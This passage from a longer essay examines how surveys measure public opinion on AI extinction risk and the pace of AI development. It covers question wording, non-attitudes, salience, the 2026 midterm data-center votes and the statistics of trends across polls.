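The most extreme example comes from a study by Karger and colleagues, linked to the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament on existential risks. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, which is about as large as the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some unlikely events.

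Most people have no feeling for very small probabilities, so they need something to compare them with. A person who thinks AI is about as likely to end humanity as lightning is to strike a particular house may still answer 1%, because 1% sounds tiny. Asking for whole percentages makes this worse, because someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to choose between 0%, which rules extinction out, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Giving people examples to compare with can also bias their answers. A list of freak accidents suggests that extinction is similarly unlikely, and adding a coin toss to the list would probably raise the answers.

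For this reason, the public's numerical estimates of extinction deserve little weight on their own. Rethink Priorities found in June 2023 that the most common estimate for 2100 was around 1%, which may partly mean "very unlikely, but not impossible". A poll that offers only ranges such as 0–20% and 20–40% might produce larger figures, because its lowest option covers everything from impossible to one in five.

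Forecasts also change when pollsters ask for a year instead of a probability. In Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues' survey, some members of the public estimated the chance that AI would have feelings by given dates, and their median for 2100 was 60%. Others gave the year by which the chance would reach given levels, and their median for a 90% chance was 2075. The public looks fairly unsure about this century in the first format and almost certain in the second. The second group couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, the two formats no longer gave significantly different median forecasts.

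AI researchers are subject to the same effect. In a 2023 survey, those who named years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for set dates expected it in 34. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The survey also introduced the two questions differently, which may explain part of the gap.

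In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 9% of adults thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. A longer time limit should raise the estimate, but it is hard to know by how much. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction over 50 years is 20% and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving any ten-year period is then the fifth root of 0.8, or about 95.6%, so the chance of extinction within ten years is about 4.4%. That person could reasonably call 20% "moderately likely" and 4.4% "slightly likely". The increase in the poll is therefore compatible with careful thinking, but because respondents answered in words, nobody can convert their answers into an average probability.

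Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. People embarrassed by their own view may still be honest about what they think others believe. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, both higher than the 9% who held that view themselves when asked directly. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's.

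Predictions about other people's opinions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of one such question, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel. If forecasters expect 25% of a panel to describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, they don't necessarily see a 25% chance of rapid progress. They might be quite certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will exaggerate.

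A good numerical question would define the outcome as the death of all human beings, set a date, allow answers such as "1 in 10,000" and offer "don't know" as a separate option. A pollster could show examples of likely and unlikely events to a random half of the sample, to measure how much the examples change the answers. The published results should include the median, the mean and the share of respondents in each range. If the answers with and without examples differ a thousandfold, the pollster should say that respondents have no stable number in mind.

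### What a p(doom) survey can show

Public lists of individual p(doom) figures have all these problems and others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean an existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also cites Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. A disaster could fit Amodei's description and still leave billions of people alive. Listing these figures together makes them look like answers to the same question. The people on such lists are also there because they are famous or have striking views.

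A survey gives many people the same question and records what they were willing to write down about their beliefs on the day they answered. It can show how widely they disagree, whether their answers change over time and whether people in different jobs answer differently, but not whether any of them are right.

Forecasters of ordinary events can build up a record. If it rains on about one in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster gave a 10% chance, the forecaster deserves trust. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one expert gives a 1% chance of extinction this century and another gives 10%, their chances of survival are 99% and 90%, so reaching 2100 would favor the first expert by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90).

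The best available substitute is to check the same people's forecasts about nearer events, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. In its spring 2026 survey, panelists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so about five sixths of the progress experts expected over eight months had occurred in less than three weeks. This is only one benchmark, and superforecasters made nearly the same mistake, with a median of 3.5 hours. Underestimating the speed of AI doesn't prove that someone also underestimates its danger, but it is a reason to doubt the precision of longer-term forecasts.

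Supporters of using expert medians can point out that AI researchers know the technology and that the average of many rough guesses is often better than a single guess. The results are also fairly stable. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% in 2023, and the medians for the general and control questions did not change between 2022 and 2023. The respondents were not mainly campaigners, since 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones. A median of 5% in a sample of nearly 2,800 published researchers also suggests that 5% is not a fringe opinion.

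Critics can answer that knowing how to build AI isn't the same as knowing how to predict its effects, and that specialists in other fields have often been poor forecasters. Answers that change with the wording can't be precise measurements. Even stable answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because researchers read the same news and arguments and could all be wrong for the same reason. Surveying more of them would average out random differences between people without correcting a shared mistake.

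It might seem sensible to give more weight to people who have thought hardest about the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. But worry may have led them to think about it, and not the other way round. The same problem affects audiences that choose to attend a talk on the subject, such as the one at Harvard whose median was near 50% before the speaker had begun. (The preprint's appendix also has a table in which 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table gives that group a median of 5% for the same outcome, so at least one of the two must be wrong.)

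The medians are good evidence against the claim that no serious AI researcher believes in the danger. They are much weaker evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 0.1% or 20%, and that difference can matter a great deal for policy. In the made-up example where AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay was worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least an eighth of a percentage point. That is only a fortieth of a 5% risk. But it is more than the whole of a 0.1% risk, so a delay that removed all of that risk still wouldn't be worth it.

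## Finding out how firmly opinions are held

A poll's topline result counts someone who has worried about AI for years the same as someone who first thought about it when the pollster called. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions even when they had no opinion beforehand, and they have several ways to estimate how many do.

### Opinions made up on the spot

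A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no prior opinion makes up on the spot. The idea comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse, whose *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

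Suppose some people have firm opinions and never switch, while everyone else flips a coin each time. If *g* is the share who flip coins, half of them will repeat their answer by luck, so the share giving the same answer twice is 1 − *g*/2. For that to equal 65%, *g* must be 70%. The model is crude, but Converse found that it fitted the answers to one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had changed their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1958 ones better.

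Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions, which a person with a steady opinion can answer differently on different days. His argument applies to AI polls too, because someone who always puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call the risk "moderate" in March and "small" in May.

George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for non-attitudes more directly. In the late 1970s they asked local residents whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first made it easy for people to say they had no opinion, about a tenth or fewer gave one. The Washington Post revived the question in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress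 did. People tended to follow their party.

A skeptic can say that answers about superintelligence are much like the views a third of Bishop's respondents gave on an imaginary law. Few people have had reason to think about superintelligence, and Bryson Gillette had to describe "Superhuman AI" to respondents before asking what should happen to it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, only 2% gave no opinion on whether AI could threaten human survival. That is suspiciously few, since people sometimes give opinions on subjects they haven't thought about.

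The best argument that most people weren't guessing is that random guesses among three answers would split evenly. In each of the four 2026 polls on the pace of AI, 60% to 64% said "too fast", including majorities of both parties in AP-NORC's poll. Pew Research Center offered four answers, counting "not sure", and only 2% chose "too slowly". If guessers had spread themselves evenly over the four, they could have made up at most 8% of the sample. By the same reasoning, the limit is 24% for the AP-NORC poll, which reported three answers and 8% for "too slowly".

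This reply deals with pure guessing, but probably few of Bishop's respondents were just guessing. They seem to have treated the act as a stand-in for something they did have feelings about, such as government in general. Likewise, many people who say AI is moving too fast may be expressing distrust of technology companies. That is a real opinion, but it could lead them to almost any position on a particular law.

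A steady total doesn't prove that individuals' opinions are steady either. Suppose 30% of people hold firm views on a yes/no question, 24% for and 6% against, and the other 70% answer by flipping a coin. Apart from sampling error, every poll will find 59% in favor (24 + 35), though most people have no opinion. YouGov twice found in one month that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, but it interviewed different samples, so we can't tell from the match whether anyone would have given the same answer again.

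Only repeat interviews with the same people can show how many changed their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, put its core AI questions to a probability-based panel in February–March 2026 (1,330 adults) and again in June–July (1,320). Its topline lists the overall percentages for both waves, which shows net change. To count the people who switched, a pollster has to match each person's two answers, which takes little extra work once the same panel members have answered twice.

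### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but just 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

About 2% of voters (27 − 25) must therefore have both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). The published figures are rounded and 2% of the sample is only about 60 people, so there could easily be no real difference. Voters who expect AI to kill everyone are apparently hardly any more likely than others to name it as a top issue. Most of the 6% who do name it must have something else in mind, such as jobs.

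The magazine's headline says these voters "don't care", but there are at least four possible explanations. One is that the belief is shallow, as when a respondent ticks "likely" because the question reminded them of films, then forgets about it a minute later.

The threat may also seem distant. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose bans in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until after the ruling. The comparison is imperfect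 because abortion had already divided American politics for decades. Voters also can't learn to take extinction seriously by living through it, so a smaller disaster would have to persuade them.

Some voters may feel helpless. A person who thinks no politician can stop AI has no reason to base their vote on the issue, however frightened they are. Most voters in January's Fox News poll doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

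Or other problems may be more urgent. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in November's congressional elections called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues. Someone who can't pay for groceries this week can rationally put that ahead of a catastrophe that may come in thirty years.

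Any of the four explanations would produce a figure as low as 6%, but follow-up questions could distinguish between them. If belief is shallow, people will often change their answer when asked again. If the threat seems distant, they should rank AI higher when asked about problems facing their grandchildren. If they feel helpless, they should say that nothing the government does would make a difference.

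Wording matters as much in salience questions as in questions about extinction. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In exit polls a few days after that figure circulated, a majority called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

| Question | Answer counted | Share of voters |
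|---|---|---|
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC News, October 2026) | AI data centers | 3% |
| What are your two top issues? (The Argument, May–June 2026) | AI | 6% |
| How big a factor were AI data centers in your vote? (Exit polls, November 2026) | Crucial or major | Over half |

A voter can call ten issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. The exit-poll question also named data centers, and the people answering it had just been through a campaign about them. The 3% understates how many voters cared about data centers, and "over half" overstates how many chose a candidate because of them.

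Concerns about AI can also show up under other headings in issue lists. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, so some of them will have answered "cost of living". Someone afraid of losing their job to AI might say "the economy". Fear of extinction has no such alternative heading, so its low ranking is harder to explain this way.

AI's low salience may not last. Gizmodo reports on a 2026 survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

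### Answers in people's own words

An open-ended question lets people show that they have nothing to say. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies put spoken questions to 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April and recorded their spoken replies. It then transcribed and categorized them.

The first question was how people felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33%, was "concerned but mixed". The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control of it, which is close to the extinction-risk view, but the firm didn't list extinction among the common worries.

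Few people mention extinction when asked "how do you feel about AI?", but that doesn't mean the fear is rare, because the question prompts people to talk about their own lives. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked what could cause human extinction, 34% of its small sample mentioned AI, robots or computers. Together, the two results suggest that many people connect AI with extinction mainly when asked about extinction. People who had thought hard about the danger would probably also mention it when asked about AI.

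The Slingshot poll mentioned existential risk in only one question, which quoted Elon Musk calling AI far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Most didn't, but their answers mainly reflect what they think of Musk.

The format did reveal when people lacked an opinion. When Slingshot named six AI companies and asked for strong feelings about any of them, most respondents had little to say because they couldn't tell the companies apart. A multiple-choice question with "favorable" and "unfavorable" boxes would have produced a percentage for each company, but many of the answers would not have reflected real opinions.

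Evan Roth Smith, a founding partner of Slingshot Strategies, goes too far when he says in the firm's announcement that no multiple-choice question can give actual insight into what people feel about AI. With open-ended questions, somebody still has to decide which replies count as "concerned but mixed", and the wording can lead people as much as in any other question. In one open-ended question, Slingshot told respondents that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel about AI. Given that wording, it is not surprising that fear was the main answer.

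Two questions about AI in war show how much opinion can depend on the example given. One described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and most respondents leaned against using AI in war. Another described how AI had helped the military identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, faster than would have been possible without it, and more people supported that use than took any other position. Slingshot suggests that respondents distinguish a tool that analyzes data from a machine that makes decisions, which is sensible. But each question also included an argument for the side its answers favored, so the shift may equally mean that many people had no settled view and went along with what they had just heard.

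### What an hour of argument changes

If opinions are firm, hearing an argument shouldn't change them much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI made the case for extinction risk for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works in science education at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the claim that language models trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

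About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger, about 20 points, because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

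The people who knew least beforehand moved most.

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Random answering can't explain this, because it would have produced about as many decreases as increases. But the attendees had just listened to a persuasive speaker for an hour, and some may have felt that a higher number was expected of them. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. They had no comparison group that skipped the event. They also didn't ask again a month later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The change in the expert row amounts to two people changing their minds.

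The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 15 newcomers are probably the most like the general public, and their answers suggest that the public's estimates are not firmly held. But this is weak evidence, because there were only 15 of them and they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

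Random assignment gives firmer results. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment with Americans recruited on Prolific between January and May 2026. Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some read articles that described AI in human terms ("how they think"), and others read the same articles in neutral language ("the mechanisms behind them"). The researchers asked participants about AI before and after the reading and dropped those who failed a reading test, which left 718 people across the two versions.

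The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect with how well they fit no effect. Across 13 measures, including fear of losing control over AI, 12 favored no effect of human-like language and one was inconclusive. This makes it only a little less likely that Monmouth University's phrase about computers that "think for themselves" caused its gloomy results in 2023, because the experiment varied the articles, not the survey questions.

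Another 97 people spent half an hour reading articles warning of catastrophe. Afterward they rated AI's effect on society much less favorably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 to 1 in favor of a change. They also had less faith in safety testing (37 to 1). The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about losing control of AI, even though this was the belief the warnings were about and the measure closest to the extinction-risk view.

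Only the result on society is safe to rely on. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the difference in questions could explain part of any change in answers. They also compared readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of people who had read something neutral.

Neither study tested an accelerationist's argument against one from someone who fears extinction, which would be the most useful comparison. The China questions in the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project raised support for fast development by 14 points, but respondents heard no opposing argument. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that, on other issues, a one-sided argument shifts people's opinions a good deal, while people who hear both sides tend to return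 to positions that fit their values. One-sided experiments may therefore make opinions on AI look less firmly held than they would be in a real debate.

A pollster could test how firmly people hold their opinions by splitting 2,000 people at random into four groups of 500. One group would read Andreessen's argument that delaying AI causes deaths, another would read MIRI's argument that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a third would read both in random order, and a fourth would read neither. All four groups would then say how fast AI development should go. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a shift like the one over China.

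### Deliberation

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin and now based at Stanford University, a pollster surveys a random sample, gives its members balanced briefing materials, has them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts from different sides, and then surveys them again. The final answers estimate what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject, not what it thinks now. They are a poor guide to how people will vote, since most voters will never give the subject that much time.

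Fishkin's group used the method on AI in October 2023, when it worked with Meta to bring together about 1,500 people online from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should slow down. Citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen randomly chosen people write recommendations, have also taken up AI, including one with 60 members in Belgium in 2024. Such assemblies are good at producing reasons and compromises, but with 60 members, one vote changes the result by nearly two percentage points, so an assembly's votes are not a substitute for a poll.

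The organizers of a deliberative poll on the pace of AI would find it hard to choose a balanced panel. Experts disagree about whether the chance of extinction is negligible or overwhelming, so the organizers would have to decide how many speakers each camp gets. A panel with one speaker from MIRI and one from e/acc would represent both ends of the debate equally, but most AI researchers would agree with neither speaker.

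### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a prominent subject. Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

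The ballot measures are the strongest evidence, because voters were choosing a policy and not a politician. Reason counts 41 local measures on data centers, most of them for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centers won all but two. Votes have consequences, so they test firmness better than poll answers do. The results are also consistent with the polls. In March, Quinnipiac found 65% of adults against an AI data center in their community. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that seven in ten were against one in a May Gallup survey, and *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that about three quarters of voters told NBC News the same on Election Day. However, the communities that voted were not a random sample. Most were in Ohio and Illinois, and a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have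 already organized.

Mansoor quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, who says that many Americans now judge data centers from the experience of living near one. People whose electricity bills have risen because of a data center are unlikely to have a non-attitude about it. But because these opinions come from local experience, the votes are weak evidence of what people think about extinction risk. A person can vote against a noisy building that uses a lot of water while having no view on superintelligence, or while hoping that someone builds it elsewhere.

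Evidence from the candidate races is much harder to interpret. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were "AI boosters". But Republicans were losing everywhere, so the figure means little unless we also know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were boosters. If that share was also 13 in 15, being a booster made no difference.

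The same problem affects the evidence from campaign spending. Hashim reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favor AI safety did well. But the main industry group, Leading the Future, was involved in only one competitive race, in South Carolina, and almost anyone who backed Democrats this year got good results.

Exit polls let us look at individual voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. In Ohio's Senate race, opponents of local data centers also voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won (CBS News, 2026). But Democrats were already more hostile to data centers, so this pattern would appear even if the issue had changed no votes. The Republican vote is more informative. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center in their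 area, but they still voted overwhelmingly Republican. Their opposition may have been sincere, but it wasn't strong enough to make them change parties.

Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Or candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to campaign on the issue. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that a position with 75% support wins votes. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats with hard-line stances on data centers did take the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, but the national mood also favored them.

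None of this directly tests how firmly people hold the extinction-risk view or accelerationism, since no ballot measure was about pausing the development of powerful AI. The election shows that opposition to data centers is firm, but until there is such a measure, election results can't show whether opinions about superintelligence are too.

### Using AI without approving of it

Accelerationists can point to a different kind of behavior. About half of American adults have used a chatbot, according to Pew, most of them by choice. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because stating an opinion has few consequences. By this argument, people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then ask a chatbot to plan their holiday show what they really think by using it.

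The argument has some force against people who say that AI is useless, but little against people who fear where AI is heading. People can use today's product without wanting a more powerful one, just as many drivers want stricter limits on car exhaust. A pause would leave present chatbots running, and a worried person who refused to use them would give up something useful without noticeably slowing companies' work on the next model.

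Some people have little choice about using AI. A 28-year-old Republican from New Jersey told Slingshot that it's sometimes "really hard to do anything without it". He called AI both helpful and potentially dangerous, and wasn't sure how much longer he could support it. Similarly, YouGov's 2023 poll found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used them.

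Pollsters would get better evidence from both sides by seeing who gives up money for their views. A pollster could offer every respondent a $5 bonus and let them give any part of it to a group that campaigns for faster AI, a group that campaigns for a pause, or a food bank. Few people would give much, but the donations of those who did would be stronger evidence than their survey answers.

### Follow-up questions that test firmness

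Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, devised a short set of follow-up questions for Time magazine in 1981 and called the result a "mushiness index". It covered how much an issue affected people personally, how much they knew and talked about it, and how likely they were to change their minds. Pollsters could ask a version for AI after the question "Should companies develop powerful AI faster than now, at the current pace, or more slowly?"

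1. "Some people have an opinion on this and others haven't thought about it. Do you have an opinion?" This should come before the main question, but for only a random half of the sample. If 90% of the other half answer the main question and 60% of this half do, about a third of the usual answers come from people who would rather have been excused.

2. "What is the main reason for your answer?" People should reply in their own words. Someone who writes "my electricity bill" and someone who writes "nobody can control it" belong in different columns.

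3. "How likely are you to change your mind about this in the next year?" The answers should run from "very likely" to "not at all likely".

4. "Suppose you agreed with a candidate on most things but not on this. Would you still vote for them?" This measures salience without making AI compete against a list of 39 issues.

5. "In the past year, have you done any of these because of your views on AI?" The list should include contacting a politician, giving money, going to a meeting, and starting or giving up an AI product, with "none of these" at the top so that it is easy to choose.

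6. One argument against the respondent's answer, followed by the main question again. People who want AI to slow down would read that delay could cost lives which new medicines might save. People who want it faster would read that developers may be unable to control what they build, and people content with the current pace would read one of the two at random. A random half should get the question again with no argument, because some people change their answer just from being asked twice.

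The pollster should then ask the same people the main question again a month later. With three answers to choose from, someone who guesses both times will repeat their answer a third of the time. If a share *g* of people guess and everyone else repeats their answer, the share who give the same answer twice is 1 − 2*g*/3. If 80% repeat their answer, *g* is 30%. Some of the people who switch answers will have changed their minds for good reasons, so the pollster also needs a benchmark, such as a question on taxes asked in both interviews. If 80% are consistent about AI and 82% about taxes, opinions on AI are about as firm as opinions on taxes, which politicians already act on.

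## Comparing polls over time and between countries

Pollsters can show whether public opinion as a whole is changing by asking a fresh sample the same question every year. Few have done this for AI. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the research, and Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, also calls comparable figures rare. Writers who want a trend are therefore tempted to piece one together from different polls.

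### False trends

Differences in wording probably explain most of the movement between the following four polls. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens, found at the start of April that 45% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race. Two months later, The Argument found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely. In September, 63% told Politico's pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk, and 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about human survival. On a graph, fear of extinction would seem to fall by 18 points in the spring and then rise by 46 points over the summer.

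A trend is trustworthy only if four things stay the same. The first is the question's wording and answer options, since just adding "not sure" can lower every other figure. The second is the population, which must not change from, say, all adults to likely voters. The third is the mode, meaning the way people answer, because people on the telephone have to volunteer that they have no opinion, while people online may see it as a box to tick. The fourth is the question's position in the questionnaire, because people who have just answered ten questions about the dangers of AI may answer the next one more pessimistically.

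Even figures from a single pollster can mislead if the questions differ. In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI. The difference in wording may explain the whole four-point gap. (AI is a technology, so the broader question should have had the higher figure.) Similarly, Quinnipiac University found that 80% were concerned in March and 73% in September, but the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival, so the figures don't show a seven-point fall.

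### The margin of error on a change

When two polls do ask the same thing, a reader still has to check that the change is larger than chance would produce. If the polls have separate samples and margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin of error on the change is

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

Quinnipiac University (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of ±3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin on the change between those two polls is ±4.7 points, so the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance.

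Testing the earlier rise requires correcting one margin of error. Quinnipiac University's April 2025 margin of ±2.5 points is that of a simple random sample of 1,562 people, whereas the March margin of ±3.3 includes the design effect. Applying March's design effect of about 1.6 to the older poll raises its margin to ±3.1. The margin on the change is then √(3.3² + 3.1²), or 4.5 points, and the 11-point rise is more than twice that.

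Some of the 11-point rise in "more harm" came from people who had previously been undecided. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period. Among people who did give an opinion, "more harm" rose from 54% (44/82) to 62% (55/89). That 8-point rise is smaller, but still more than chance would explain.

The formula is too cautious when both polls question the same people. If people's two answers have a correlation of *r*, the margin on the change shrinks to

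√(*m*₁² + *m*₂² − 2*rm*₁*m*₂)

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives a margin of ±3.5 points for its summer survey, and most respondents seem to have also taken the spring survey. The margin on a change between the two surveys would be about 5 points if the samples were separate, but about 3 if the same people took both and their answers had a correlation of 0.6 (an assumed figure).

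A single striking change picked from a long list may also be due to chance. Quinnipiac University asked about ten of the same questions on attitudes to AI in 2025 and 2026. If nobody had changed their mind and the questions were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one change larger than its margin of error. An 11-point rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but a 5-point rise might not be.

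### What has risen since 2023

YouGov has the longest series on extinction. In its original April poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% were concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov asked 1,989 adults in November. MarketingProfs reports the low point, 36%, from a survey that ended in early December 2024. YouGov (2025) covers March and June 2025 and also reports worry about jobs and AI's effects on society. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) adds a January figure for worry about AI's effects on society.

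| YouGov survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – | – |
| July 2023 | – | 35% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| March 2024 | – | 35% | – |
| August 2024 | – | 34% | – |
| December 2024 | 36% | – | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | – | 40% |
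| June 2025 | 43% | 35% | 47% |
| January 2026 | – | – | 49% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 36% | 46% |

The recent surveys each have a margin of about ±4 points, so a change between two of them has to be larger than about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Concern about extinction rose by 9 points between December 2024 and April 2026, which is a real increase, but concern was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023. The starting date an article chooses can therefore determine whether it reports that fear of extinction is climbing or that it hasn't changed in three years.

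The first poll in the series had three questions, while in April 2026 the extinction question was the last of 30 published ones, after a long list of possible harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. If the list made people more worried, the true trend since 2023 could be slightly downward. The share who weren't sure also rose, from 13% to 18%, but this increase doesn't change the conclusion, since leaving those people out gives 53% in 2023 and 54% in 2026.

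The share of people who expect AI to be bad for society rose from 34% to 47% in about six months, then leveled off. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) puts the share with negative views at "just over 50%" in May 2026, up from 34% "three years ago". YouGov dates a reading of 34% to December 2024. If Axios means the same reading, the rise took about a year and a half rather than three years, and most of it happened by the summer of 2025.

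Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar dip and recovery on a different question, which Gallup asks with Bentley University. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. That option is probably the main reason Gallup's figure is so much lower than Quinnipiac University's 55%.

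Pew Research Center's series has no such dip. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults and found that about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited. On this measure, concern rose most between 2021 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, and has changed much less since.

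Together, the series support the claim that Americans have become more negative about AI since 2024, but the evidence that they are more afraid of it than in 2023 is much weaker.

### Fear of extinction and fear for jobs

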